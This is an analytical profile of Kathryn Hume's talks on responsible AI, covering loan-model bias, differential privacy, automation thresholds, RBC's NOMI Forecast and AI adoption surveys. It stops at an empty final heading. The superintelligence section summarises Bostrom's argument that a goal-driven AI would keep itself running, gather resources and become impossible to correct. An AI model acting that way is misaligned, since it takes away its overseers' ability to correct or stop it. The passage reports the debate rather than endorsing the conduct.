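# Kathryn Hume's talks and podcast interviews on responsible AI, 2016 to 2022

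## Who Kathryn Hume is and what record the talks left

Kathryn Hume is a technology executive who gave talks and interviews between 2016 and 2021 about how companies should use machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Many dealt with responsible AI, the practice of building and using AI so that it is fair to people and protects their privacy, and so that someone can explain its effects and is accountable for them. Hume came to the subject from business. She worked in sales, product and management, first at a research firm in New York, then at a startup in Toronto, and from 2019 at the Royal Bank of Canada (RBC), the country's largest bank.

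### Career

Hume studied mathematics and comparative literature at the University of Chicago and earned a doctorate in comparative literature at Stanford, according to the Vector Institute's *Kathryn Hume*, a staff biography. Her dissertation, mainly on Descartes, Leibniz and Newton, dealt with 17th-century epistemology, or "what was knowledge at the time", as she put it in Weights & Biases' *Kathryn Hume*, a podcast interview from December 2021. She said in the same interview that academic jobs in the field were scarce and that, since she was already at Stanford, she went into tech.

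Before she worked in machine learning, Hume was a principal consultant at the software company Intapp, where she worked on data privacy, security and compliance, according to RightsCon's speaker biography, *Kathryn Hume*. She then joined Fast Forward Labs, which researched new machine learning techniques and helped Fortune 500 companies use them. Cloudera, a data software company, later bought it. Hume was director of sales and marketing at Fast Forward Labs when theCUBE (2016), a technology video programme, interviewed her. In January 2017, the blog Pioneer Productions (2017) introduced her as director of sales. By April she was president, according to TWIML's *Selling AI to the Enterprise with Kathryn Hume* (2017), the notes to an episode of the podcast This Week in Machine Learning & AI.

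Later in 2017 Hume moved to Toronto to become vice-president of product and strategy at integrate.ai, which sold large businesses online software that used AI to win customers and keep them satisfied. O'Reilly's *Kathryn Hume* (2018), a conference biography, also lists her as a venture partner in those years at ffVC, a firm that invests in young technology companies, where she advised AI startups and looked for new ones to invest in.

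She joined Borealis AI, RBC's machine learning research lab, in mid-January 2019 as director of business development. The lab, now called RBC Borealis, builds machine learning systems for the bank's divisions. Hume was its interim head by the time of the 2021 interview, and had become RBC's vice-president for digital investments technology by the time the episode came out. She was later chief technology officer of Tangerine Bank, and now leads AI engineering at the Vector Institute, a Toronto centre for AI research.

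Hume had something to promote in nearly all of these jobs. At Fast Forward Labs and integrate.ai, it was a service or product for large companies. At the bank, it was the lab itself. RBC Borealis (2019) said in announcing her appointment that one of her tasks was to raise the lab's "brand profile among key audiences", so public speaking was part of the job. An executive in that position has a reason to present the risks of machine learning as manageable with a good process. But Hume also saw projects from inside large companies, which outside critics seldom do, so her commercial interest is a reason to check her claims rather than dismiss them.

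Some of the hosts had interests too. TWIML's *Operationalizing Ethical AI with Kathryn Hume* (2018) introduces an episode about integrate.ai's white paper on responsible AI. In the episode notes, TWIML thanked a sponsor, Georgian Partners, an investment firm that backs business software companies. Hume also discussed the white paper on Georgian's own podcast.

### The basic terms, with a loan as the example

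Most of what Hume said about responsible AI concerns supervised learning, which means training a model on examples with known answers so that it can predict the answers for new cases. Her example in the 2019 announcement was a set of pictures that people have labelled "cat". A bank could do the same with records of 50,000 past loans. Each record would hold what the bank knew about the borrower on the day of the application, such as income, debts and missed payments, and whether the borrower later repaid or defaulted. Training repeatedly compares the model's predictions with those outcomes and adjusts the weight on each input to reduce the errors. The resulting formula uses a new applicant's details to estimate the chance of default.

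A very small formula of this kind, with invented numbers, might be:

score = −2 + 3 × (debt as a share of yearly income) + 0.8 × (missed payments in the past year)

chance of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

An applicant who owes 40% of a year's income and has missed one payment has a score of −2 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 0, which gives a 50% chance of default. Without the missed payment, the score would be −0.8 and the chance about 31%. If the bank refuses everyone whose chance of default is above 40%, a loan officer can tell this applicant that the missed payment led to the refusal.

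If the bank replaces the formula with a neural network, in which thousands or millions of weights act on mixtures of the inputs, the new model may predict defaults better, but the loan officer can no longer give that short answer. An engineer could print out every weight and still be unable to say in a sentence why this applicant was refused. Such a model is called a black box because people cannot readily follow how it gets from input to output. Explainability is the degree to which someone can explain, in terms people understand, why a model gave a particular output. It depends on the listener, since an explanation that satisfies the bank's own statisticians may mean nothing to the applicant.

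An explainable model can still treat people badly. The bank knows only whether the people it approved repaid their loans, so its 50,000 examples leave out everyone it refused. If its staff used to turn away people from one part of town who would have repaid, the records contain no repayments from them to correct the mistake, and even a readable formula can repeat it. Responsible AI therefore covers more than explainability. For the loan model, it also covers who is wrongly refused, which personal data the bank may use, and who answers to the customer when a decision is wrong.

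Hume saw these matters as the responsibility of the people who build the system. In the 2019 announcement she said "Ethics occurs in the trenches", meaning in the tactical choices that colleagues from different departments make together while they build a model. The 40% cut-off in the example is one such choice. Training the model doesn't produce the cut-off, so somebody at the bank has to decide how many good borrowers to turn away to avoid one default.

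She also connected supervised learning with her dissertation, which she described in 2019 as a study of habit, or repeated action, as a way of producing knowledge. She had come to think that she had "inadvertently" written a history of supervised learning. In the 2021 interview she explained the link through Descartes, who in her reading told people to sit in a room and repeat a line of thought for days until thinking clearly became a habit. She suggested that a model does something similar when it trains on pictures of dogs and cats until it has learned the pattern. The host, Lukas Biewald, pointed out that a person meditating has no input. Hume, who had already called the analogy loose, agreed that there was none apart from the training of one's own mind. The analogy is looser than her 2019 remark implies, because supervised learning needs answers from outside, such as the loan model's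 records of who repaid, and Descartes had none in his room.

Hume, who trained as a historian of ideas, said in 2019 that she had never asked whether Descartes or Newton was right, only what they thought they were thinking. She said she now did the same with researchers and bankers, so that each could understand the other. Much of her public speaking was this kind of translation, for people who bought or managed machine learning but did not build it.

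### The surviving record

Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of Kathryn Hume*, an automatic catalogue, lists 27 episodes under that name, but seven concern other people. Four are about a literary scholar who writes on myth, fantasy and contemporary fiction. She is easy to confuse with the executive, who has a literature doctorate, especially because one of the scholar's books is *Calvino's Fictions: Cogito and Cosmos*. The other three feature an Australian consultant on workforce planning and workplace learning. The remaining twenty episodes include repeats. Machine Yearning posted one interview both in full and in three parts, Product Love posted its episode in April 2018 and again in November 2019, and Ask AI has two entries of almost the same length, two days apart. That leaves about fifteen separate appearances.

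Some of the posted dates are misleading. The Georgian Impact Podcast's *Bringing Ethics and Privacy to Machine Learning* (2019) and *Trust and the Data Scientist's Dilemma* (2019) are both dated 25 November 2019, ten months after Hume joined the bank, yet both introduce her as a vice-president of integrate.ai. An unrelated episode, *Data Trust by Design with Nathan Kinch* (2019), has the same date, so someone probably uploaded the back catalogue all at once. The second Hume episode refers to the white paper as recent, and TWIML called it newly released in December 2018, so the conversation most likely took place within a few weeks of that, before she changed jobs. A heading on theCUBE's page for the 2016 interview reads February 2020, but the write-up is from 5 February 2016 and the event was Fast Forward Labs' Innovation Day of that year.

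Several of the main appearances were in Canada. Centre for Ethics, University of Toronto's *Ethics of AI in Context* (2018) gives the abstract of Hume's lecture on bias and explainability and links to a video. The lecture also has a formal citation in the online journal C4eJ, as Hume's *Ethical Algorithms* (2018). Hume also spoke in Toronto at the 2018 RightsCon, a yearly conference on human rights and technology, which ran from 16 to 18 May according to the *Outcomes Report* (2018) by its organiser, Access Now. Startupfest's *Kathryn Hume*, a speaker page, gives no year or talk title, but it describes her as at integrate.ai and formerly president of Fast Forward Labs, which places the appearance between spring 2017 and January 2019. World Science Festival's *Kathryn Hume*, a participant page, also lacks a year and a talk title and can be dated in the same way.

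O'Reilly's *Building an AI-first enterprise culture* (2018) is the abstract of a briefing for executives in New York. In August 2018, Pendo, which makes software for product managers, published *Full Transcript*, a lightly edited text of the Product Love interview.

| Date | Host | Hume's job at the time | Subject | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2016 | theCUBE | Director of sales and marketing, Fast Forward Labs | Machine learning for companies; jobs | Video, written summary with quotations |
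| 21 Apr 2017 | TWIML, episode 20 | President, Fast Forward Labs | AI adoption in large companies | Recording, show notes |
| 2 Nov 2017 | Life of the Mind | Vice-president, integrate.ai | AI and 17th-century philosophy | Recording, Ivy.fm notes |
| 2017 or 2018 | Startupfest | Vice-president, integrate.ai | Not given | Speaker page |
| 20 Mar 2018 | Centre for Ethics, University of Toronto | Vice-president, integrate.ai | Bias and explainability | Abstract, video, audio |
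| Apr 2018 | Product Love | Vice-president, integrate.ai | AI in products; privacy | Pendo transcript, recording |
| 1 May 2018 | O'Reilly AI Conference, New York | Vice-president, integrate.ai | Company culture and AI | Abstract |
| 16–18 May 2018 | RightsCon Toronto | Vice-president, integrate.ai | Not given | Speaker listing |
| June 2018 | Ask AI | Vice-president, integrate.ai | Introduction to AI, bias, explainability | Recording, Ivy.fm notes |
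| 10 Aug 2018 | HBR IdeaCast | – | "Designing AI to Make Decisions" | – |
| 23 Oct 2018 | The AI Effect | Vice-president, integrate.ai | Barriers to adoption (one of five guests) | Recording, Ivy.fm notes |
| 14 Dec 2018 | TWIML, episode 210 | Vice-president, integrate.ai | White paper on responsible AI | Recording, show notes |
| Probably before mid-Jan 2019 | The Georgian Impact Podcast, episodes 60 and 87 | Vice-president, integrate.ai | Ethics and privacy; the white paper | Recordings, show notes |
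| 8 Oct 2019 | The Feed | Director of product and business development, Borealis AI | Responsible use of AI | Recording, Ivy.fm notes |
| 4 Mar 2020 | Tonya Hall Innovation Show (ZDNet) | Senior director, Borealis AI | Making AI projects succeed | Recording, Ivy.fm notes |
| 16 Dec 2021 | Weights & Biases | Interim head, Borealis AI | Machine learning in a bank | Full transcript, recording |

Only the Product Love and Weights & Biases interviews have open transcripts, and the second comes with a warning that an outside service made it and that it may contain errors. It gives the philosopher Daniel Dennett's name as "Dan Dunnet", and one section heading has "casual inference" where Hume was talking about causal inference. The 2016 write-up preserves a few of her sentences. Asked about machines taking people's jobs, Hume said nobody yet knew how far they could replace skilled middle-class workers.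 Before worrying about a robot takeover, she said, "let's actually make robots that work".

For most of the other appearances, the written evidence is someone else's description. Hosts write show notes, often to attract listeners. In its notes, Georgian asks whether it is unethical for a company to skip its checks for bias, but Hume's answer is in the recording. An abstract is closer to the speaker's own account, but it is written before the talk. The abstract for Hume's March 2018 talk in Toronto is good evidence of what she planned to argue, but weak evidence of how she argued it or what she conceded when the audience asked questions.

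Hume's last known appearance was in December 2021. Ivy.fm's catalogue has two later entries, both from 2024, but they belong to the literary scholar and the Australian consultant.

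## The 2018 Toronto lecture and the framework for responsible AI

Hume gave the lecture "Ethical Algorithms: Bias and Explainability in Machine Learning Systems" at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics on 20 March 2018. In the abstract, she advised businesses to look for bias across the whole life of a machine learning product, "not just algorithms". She promised to present a framework for holding systems accountable in a way that was meaningful to the people they affect, and to describe the technical methods that reduce bias. She also planned to discuss how to trade accuracy against explainability, a subject she returned to in 2021.

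A month later, in the Product Love interview that Pendo transcribed, Hume said that machine learning systems often repeat people's past mistakes because they learn from data. Johnson explains in *Algorithmic Bias* that a program can pick up social patterns from its training data without programmers intending it, and that the bias is hard to find because each step looks innocuous. But old data is only one source of bias, as a single loan model shows.

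### How bias enters a loan model

This example uses invented numbers and does not come from Hume. A bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two districts, North and South. In each, 900 applicants would repay in full and 100 would default.

Defaults can take years to show up, so the bank chooses to have its model predict an earlier sign of trouble, a payment more than 30 days late in the first year. All the future defaulters pay late, but 50 good borrowers in North and 140 in South also do. The number is higher in South because more people there have seasonal jobs. The default rate is 10% in both places, but the late payment rate is 15% in North and 24% in South, so the bank's choice makes South look riskier before it has collected any data.

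It then takes its training examples from old loans. Staff used to approve 800 of every 1,000 applicants from North and only 200 from South, and within each district they chose no better than chance. That gives 120 late payers among 800 borrowers in North and 48 among 200 in South. The labels add another error. North's branch manager settles by phone with half the late payers and never records the delay, so North's recorded rate drops to 60 in 800, or 7.5%. South's manager records every late payment, so the rate there stays at 24%.

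Suppose the engineers now have two models. Model A gets 8% of the North records and 25% of the South records wrong, for 64 + 50 = 114 errors. Model B gets 11% and 15% wrong, for 88 + 30 = 118 errors. If the objective is to minimise errors, the bank ends up with model A, which is wrong about one in four people from South. This could happen even if every record were correct, because an objective that counts all errors equally favours the group with more records. Stinson (2025) argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* that bias can lie in an algorithm as well as in its data, and this step is a simple example.

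When the model goes live, the bank refuses anyone whose predicted chance of paying late is above 20%. Most people from South start near 24%, and the bank turns down 850 of the next 1,000. Only 100 of those 1,000 would have defaulted, so at least 750 of the people it refused would have repaid. In North it refuses 100. A year later the bank retrains the model on the loans it made, 900 from North and 150 from South. South's share of the data has fallen from 20% to 14%, and the bank has no record of how the 750 would have behaved.

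One technical remedy is to give each South record four times the weight, so that the two districts count equally in training. Model A then scores 64 + 200 = 264 and model B scores 88 + 120 = 208, so the bank gets model B. This improvement is easy to make, but the new model still learns from labels that exaggerate South's risk. To correct the labels, the bank has to choose a better target and get North's manager to record late payments. It may also have to lend to some people it would normally refuse, to find out whether they repay. The example supports both of Hume's points, that technical remedies exist and that a business that looks only at the algorithm will miss most of the problem.

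It is harder to say what accountability would mean to the 750, because the abstract doesn't define "meaningful." A refused applicant would probably want a reason, and someone at the bank who could reverse the decision. But "high risk of late payment" would describe the model's output accurately without helping the applicant find the fault, since the applicant can't see that North's records are incomplete. Only the bank, or an auditor with access to its data, could compare the two districts. In Hume's abstract, businesses apply the framework, and the people affected have no stated role.

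### The white paper

Late in 2018 integrate.ai published *Responsible AI in Consumer Enterprise*, a white paper by Hume and her team. The framework she had promised in March was probably an early version of it. The fullest description of the paper is an unsigned entry under the same title in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, does not vet the tools it lists.

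According to the entry, the framework covers the privacy, security and ethics choices a business faces when it uses machine learning on consumer data. It divides them into the many small decisions a team makes while building a system, as in agile software development, where teams work in short cycles and adjust as they go. Business and risk teams decide which constraints a project needs and what outcome it should achieve. The scientists then find the best algorithm for that goal. The paper has detailed guidance for the people who build systems and broader questions for executives, but it isn't a guide to regulatory compliance or a full list of risk controls.

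The catalogue entry's main practical claim is that a business wastes time if its ethics review starts after the system exists, and that early accountability speeds up innovation. The loan example supports part of this. Before training, the bank can switch from late payments to defaults by using a different column of its records, but after launch it would have to retrain the model and reset the cut-off. Early review would probably miss the phone calls in North, though, which might be discovered only when a scientist asked why the two branches' records looked so different. The shrinking share of South borrowers appears only after a year of lending. The entry gives no figures for the claim that accountability speeds up work, and it lists no cases of companies using the framework.

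The division of labour is also too strict. If business and risk teams set the goal and scientists only optimise for it, the scientists, who know the data best, have no clear duty to question it. Hume's 2019 remark that ethics happens "in the trenches", among colleagues from different departments, fits the loan case better.

The pages for the two interviews about the paper don't set out the framework's stages or questions, or report what Hume said about them. According to the TWIML notes, the framework is for e-commerce and other consumer-facing companies, and Hume and the host discussed its structure and some of the questions it raises. The topics listed for Georgian's *Trust and the Data Scientist's Dilemma with Kathryn Hume* include how ethics can "make or break a company" and how machine learning can harm people.

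Hume kept speaking on the subject after she joined the bank. Class Central's course listing *Responsible AI* points to a 26-minute talk she gave at the Toronto Machine Learning Series in 2019. The listing's longer title, "Responsible AI: Principles and Practices for Ethical Machine Learning", may be the website's own, because the video is called "TMLS2019 - Kathryn Hume".

### Privacy

Episode 60 of The Georgian Impact Podcast covered privacy, along with ethics and transparency. The show notes don't include Hume's views, but the Product Love transcript does.

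When asked where to draw the line on privacy, Hume began with consent. She cited a *New York Times* article by the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci and said that the law treats people as having agreed to a company's data policy because they clicked a button or used the service, which she called "kind of a legal fiction at this point." She expected privacy law to change, and mentioned the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which was to take effect about six weeks later.

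Hume was more excited about technical solutions. She found it "a little creepy" when companies combined data from different parts of a person's life to target an advertisement, but she liked the idea of a phone that learned its owner's tastes without sending the details to Google. For example, she wanted it to find her some avant-garde theatre and a good sushi restaurant when she had 24 hours in Berlin. She said a technique called differential privacy made this possible. It adds a little random noise to results, so a company can learn about its customers as a group without being able to trace the results to any individual.

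Hume ran two methods together here. Processing data on the phone keeps the raw details away from the company. Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about a person from a result that the company computes or publishes. An engineer can use either without the other. In the standard definition, a randomised procedure M has differential privacy at level ε if, for any two data sets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and any set of results S,

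P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S)

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can raise the probability of any result by at most about 10.5%. A smaller ε gives more privacy and needs more noise.

From this Hume drew what she called an "ironic paradoxical twist": more data might protect individuals better, because each person becomes one of many points in a bell curve. The arithmetic partly supports her. If a bank publishes the number of customers who paid late, with the usual noise for ε = 0.1, the count will be off by about 10 on average, however many customers there are. That is an error of 10 percentage points for 100 customers, but only 0.01 percentage points for 100,000. A large company can therefore use strong protection and still get useful statistics.

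But a large dataset hides individuals only if their records look alike. If the bank adds each customer's postcode, employer and date of birth, many customers become unique in its records, even among millions. Extra details like these usually make people easier to pick out, although having more people in the data can help. Hume did say that the benefit depended on extra technical protection. She overstated that protection when she said the noise makes it "impossible" to find the individual, because the definition only limits how much information leaks, and the leaks from repeated releases add up.

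Companies also have little incentive to pay for that protection. *Artificial Intelligence and Consumer Privacy* explains that a company that collects data usually keeps the benefits, such as better predictions of demand, while the harm from later misuse, such as identity theft, often falls on the consumer. The victim may have given the same information to hundreds of sellers and can seldom tell which one leaked it. Yet in the same interview, the quick change Hume most recommended to product managers was to add a "widget or pixel" that would start collecting new data on what users do, saying that "with that data, the sky's the limit."

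The host, Eric Boduch, told her that "the more data, the safer you are" would be hard to sell to the public. Hume agreed that it was counterintuitive and compared it with self-driving cars, where a vivid crash influences people more than a lower death rate. The comparison works only if the public's problem is with probability. People may also doubt that a company will add the noise, and Hume's remark about consent gives them reason to.

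### Superintelligence and machine consciousness

Hume opens the Toronto abstract by claiming that, over the previous year, public debate had largely moved from "speculative fear about rogue superintelligent systems" to the way machine learning can make discrimination worse. She had argued for that shift in a 2017 article on five distractions in public talk about AI: the end of work, chatbots, universal basic income, existential risk and legal personhood for machines. getAbstract's summary for business readers, *5 Distractions that Cloud Our Thinking About AI*, lists the technology site VentureBeat as the publisher. TOPBOTS, another technology site, reprinted the text from Hume's blog.

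Hume complained that people were deferring to Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk on the risk that AI could wipe out humanity, much as medieval scholars had deferred to Aristotle. She also objected to the "chicken-little logic" of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. In her view, preparing for the worst possible outcome drew attention away from social harms that AI was already making worse. She pointed to people working on those harms, such as an intern at Fast Forward Labs who had used the tool FairML to look for racial bias in criminal sentencing algorithms. She wrote that ethics was not the first concern of executives at large companies, but predicted that fear for their reputation would move them to act, as it had in information security.

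The complaint about deference is fair, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's argument, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out in steps. People find it hard to specify what they want a system to do. Almost any goal gives a system a reason to keep running and to acquire resources. If such a system also made itself far more capable than people, they might be unable to correct it. Critics can dispute each step, but none relies on a famous name. The first step is a larger version of the bank's mistake when it trained its model to predict late payments instead of defaults. Hume dismissed the fear of machines running amok as an old idea from Goethe's 1797 poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", but the poem illustrates the problem well, because the enchanted broom fetches water as the apprentice ordered and he can't make it stop.

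Swoboda and colleagues also examine the charge of distraction. Critics say talk of existential risk feeds hype and investment and lets technology executives dominate policy. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that such talk caused the investment boom, for which ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, and add that more money could fund work on both present and future harms. The paper is not neutral, because Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

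Some independent evidence supports the same side. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, cites a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about current harms. That counts against the idea that each person has a fixed amount of concern. Funders and regulators may behave differently, since they have budgets to divide. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, whom the review also cites, argue that influential plans for governing AI can leave out documented harms. Hume's complaint was about public debate, so the study addresses only part of it.

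The two concerns can also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms from existing systems could also worsen other threats to humanity. It is a position paper and leaves estimates of likelihood to later work. If the argument is right, people worried about extinction have another reason to care about the biased systems that worried Hume.

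Separately, Hume expressed doubts about machine consciousness. When Lukas Biewald asked her about sentient AI in the 2021 Weights & Biases interview, she said she struggled with the argument that models would become conscious as computation grew and they became more complex: "I just don't really see it." Biewald replied that human consciousness seems to come from some physical process, so more complicated computation might produce it too. Hume accepted much of this. She called herself a materialist, did not believe in a soul, and was drawn to Daniel Dennett's view that the self is a useful illusion, like the screen that hides a computer's workings from its user. In the 2017 article she had also doubted that engineers could build a self-aware being that avoids suffering, but added that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, might change her mind.

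None of this bears on whether AI could be dangerous. Bostrom's argument requires a system that pursues a goal competently, whether or not it feels anything. Misuse doesn't require consciousness either. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration in which Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI system for designing medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known. That system was neither superintelligent nor rogue, so Hume's 2018 contrast between speculative fear and present discrimination leaves out this kind of risk.

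## Talks on why businesses struggle to use machine learning

Before Hume lectured on ethics, she often talked about why large companies found machine learning hard to use. In April 2017, as president of Fast Forward Labs, she discussed this in "Selling AI to the Enterprise", episode 20 of the TWIML podcast. According to TWIML's brief episode notes, she gave examples of how companies were using machine learning and talked about the challenges they faced and what her firm had learned from helping them.

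In a Harvard Business Review article from that year, *How to Spot a Machine Learning Opportunity*, Hume wrote that companies were short of data scientists, but also of executives and nontechnical staff who could spot a use for AI. These people needed a rough idea of how the algorithms work, though not the ability to write code, so that they could help the data scientists find problems worth solving.

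### The 2018 briefing

On 1 May 2018, Hume returned to the subject in a 40-minute briefing for executives at the O'Reilly AI Conference in New York. O'Reilly lists the session in its video collection. In the session's abstract, *Executive Briefing*, Hume (2018) blamed companies' habits more than the technology. Data had historically belonged to the chief financial officer's department, where companies used software designed for certainty to account for and report on past transactions.

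Hume called for a "radical shift from a deterministic to a probabilistic mindset" and listed what it would require of each department. A ledger entry showing that a customer paid a $75 phone bill on 3 March is either right or a mistake that someone should correct. A model, however, might give an 88% chance that the next payment will leave the account on 3 April. If the money leaves on 5 April, the prediction could still have been a good one, and the only way to find out is to count how often such predictions come true.

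Engineering managers would have to adjust their agile methods to leave room for experiments, because a team training a model can't promise that the data contain a useful pattern. Designers would have to present statistical output in terms nontechnical people understand. Lawyers and privacy staff would have to rewrite software contracts for products that depend on data, and perhaps settle whether a supplier may train its models on a client's records. Compliance staff would have to deal with bias and interpretability, the subject of the white paper later that year. Managers would have to decide how certain a prediction must be before the model acts on it without human approval, and calm employees' fears for their jobs.

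The contrast between certainty and probability is overstated for banks. In the 2021 Weights & Biases interview, Hume said that banks had historically used statistical models, such as linear regressions, to decide how much to lend. A credit department that sets interest rates by the risk of default already works with probabilities. The shift is harder for teams that have never worked with probabilities, such as the people who run a bank's mobile app.

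### Confidence thresholds and human review

Hume assigned managers the task of choosing a confidence threshold, the level of model certainty above which a business automates a decision. Below it, a person decides, which engineers call keeping a human in the loop. The abstract doesn't explain how to choose the threshold, but managers can do so with a simple comparison of costs.

Suppose a company uses a model to send customers' emails to the right department. An employee can sort an email for $1, and a misdirected email costs the company $20 in wasted time. If the model is right with probability p, automation is cheaper when

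(1 − p) × 20 < 1

which means p must be above 95%. For an email that reports fraud, a mistake might cost $500. The threshold then rises to 99.8%, and employees would end up reading nearly all of these emails.

The calculation assumes that employees never make mistakes, so a manager who relies on it will automate too little. If employees misdirect 2% of emails, sorting one by hand costs 1 + 0.02 × 20 = $1.40, and the threshold falls to 93%. For fraud reports, the cost is 1 + 0.02 × 500 = $11, and the threshold falls to 97.8%.

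The model's certainty also has to match how often it is right. If only 85% of the emails it marks as 95% certain reach the right department, the company gets three times as many errors as the manager planned for. Human review can also fail, for instance when a hurried employee sees the model's guess beside each email and simply approves it.

### The cash-flow forecaster

In the 2021 interview, Hume described a payment forecaster, her best-documented example of a model that reached customers. RBC (2021) announced it that September as NOMI Forecast, the first use of Borealis AI's technology in the bank's retail services. It showed customers which pre-authorised payments were due to leave their account over the next seven days, so they could move money in time to avoid an overdraft.

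The model was an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. It predicted the amount and date of each payment. The team added an attention mechanism, which lets a network give some past payments more weight than others, partly to handle price rises. If a phone bill goes from $75 to $85, a simple model may extrapolate and predict $95 next. Energy bills also change with the seasons, and people who pay by hand don't always pay on the same day.

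Biewald thought this approach was complicated and asked whether it did much better than a simpler baseline. Hume said she had asked her team the same question. She explained why the problem was messy but didn't give a comparison. Many pre-authorised payments go out on the same date every month, so a rule that copies last month's date would probably get a large share of them right. Without a comparison with that baseline, nobody can tell how much the neural network added.

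For pre-approved payments, such as a Spotify subscription, Hume recalled that the model got the date right to within three days about 98% of the time, and exactly right 88% or 89% of the time. These figures are rough, because she was speaking from memory, corrected herself halfway, and then gave almost the same range for how accuracy varied between types of payment.

Out of 10,000 payments, 8,800 or 8,900 would leave on the predicted day, another 900 to 1,000 would be one to three days off, and 200 would be further off. If the errors are independent, a customer with five payments in a week has about a 54% chance (0.885⁵) that all five dates are right. A payment that leaves earlier than predicted can overdraw the account before the customer has moved any money, while a later one usually does little harm. Hume didn't say how the errors split between early and late, or how often the amount was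 right.

The 98% is also easier to reach than it sounds. If Hume meant three days either way, a prediction for the middle day of the seven-day window would count as correct if the payment came on any day in that window.

The bank's staff negotiated what the task should be while they worked on it. Hume said machine learning researchers would like a business partner to arrive with a defined task, a baseline and a target for improvement, but "I don't think I've ever seen an instance where that happens". The partners usually bring an idea, and her team looks through the data to see whether it could work. She first assumed that a cash-flow forecast would cover six months, but the partners wanted one week. This made the task much easier, because most of next week's bills are ones the customer already pays, while over six months the customer may add subscriptions or start a new job.

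They also had to agree on what counted as good enough. Hume said business partners would always prefer "a rules-based system that works like clockwork". Her team took them through the cases where a prediction might be wrong and asked how each would affect the customer, until the partners were comfortable with the model as a starting point. It helped that the stakes were low. A wrong forecast gives the customer a misleading reminder, but the customer still decides what to do, and the bank doesn't move any money based on the forecast. The executives also had to accept losing some overdraft fees. According to Hume, they did so because they thought a helpful service would be better for customer loyalty.

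This supports part of the briefing, since people outside the lab had to accept a product that would sometimes be wrong, and several departments had to work on it. Maryam Khoshyomn, the product lead, said in an article on RBC's recruitment site that researchers developed the algorithms, software engineers put them into live use, and the digital team applied what it had learned from earlier NOMI features. But the bank didn't need to change the whole company's mindset first. Her partners changed their minds by discussing particular errors in one product.

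More than 900,000 customers had tried NOMI Forecast by April 2023, according to RBC Borealis' *More than 900,000 RBC clients use NOMI Forecast since 2021 launch* (2023), and the bank had extended it to e-transfers, which Hume had called harder to predict, as well as bill payments and salaries. The announcement has no figures on accuracy or on how many overdrafts customers avoided, so it is evidence that customers wanted the feature, but not that they benefited from it.

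### Why projects fail after the model works

At the end of the interview, Biewald asked where the most painful bottlenecks were between wanting a model and getting it to work in practice. Hume said she had seen "tons of projects fail" after a team built a good model, because the team handed it over without fitting it into the business process.

Such a team may have overlooked where the live data is stored. Researchers train a model on a copy of past records, but in production someone has to move new records from the bank's systems to wherever the model runs. The team also has to know whether the business needs predictions monthly, weekly or in real time.

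Quirks in existing processes can also cause problems. In Hume's example, a model produces a monthly list for a call centre, which seems easy until the team learns that staff do something to the data in the third week of every month that spoils the output. They might, for instance, write off small debts that week. A call centre using a list from the second week would then chase customers who no longer owe anything. This could happen even if the model had passed every test on old data.

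Even when the predictions are timely and correct, staff may not change how they work. A forecast of call volumes saves nothing if the manager schedules the same number of people every day. Hume thought a company should act on the predictions, for example by changing its staffing or collecting new data that would improve the process.

She named no failed projects and gave no count, and she said she was speaking about large enterprises rather than software companies. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives similar evidence from medicine. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

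### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Far more companies use AI now, though the size of the increase depends on how the survey question is worded. The U.S. Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. The share that reported using it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*. In November 2025, the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and the share jumped to about 18%. The new question also covers simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, put the latest figure at 25.0%.

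Large companies like those Hume advised are further ahead. According to a calculation in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, the share of companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. But most use is narrow. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a working paper based on the Census survey, found that 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions.

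Other measures of AI use are much higher. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which appears to use data from the payment card company Ramp, found that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives said it had not affected their firm's employment or productivity over the previous three years.

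*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found a similar gap. Eighty per cent of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to it, about the same as a year earlier. One would expect this if, as Hume said, people use the new tool but otherwise work as before. About 6% of respondents reported a large effect on profit, and their organisations tended to redesign the work around AI instead of adding it to existing processes. The survey can't show that redesign caused the profits, since successful companies may have more money for it, and McKinsey sells advice on such projects.

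Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make a broader version of Hume's argument. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Their example is drug discovery, which AI may well speed up, though new drugs must still go through years of clinical trials. They don't treat such bottlenecks as permanent, and want research into making trials faster. They also use the essay to announce their new organisation for studying these bottlenecks, so they have a stake in the subject.

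### Whether better models remove the obstacles

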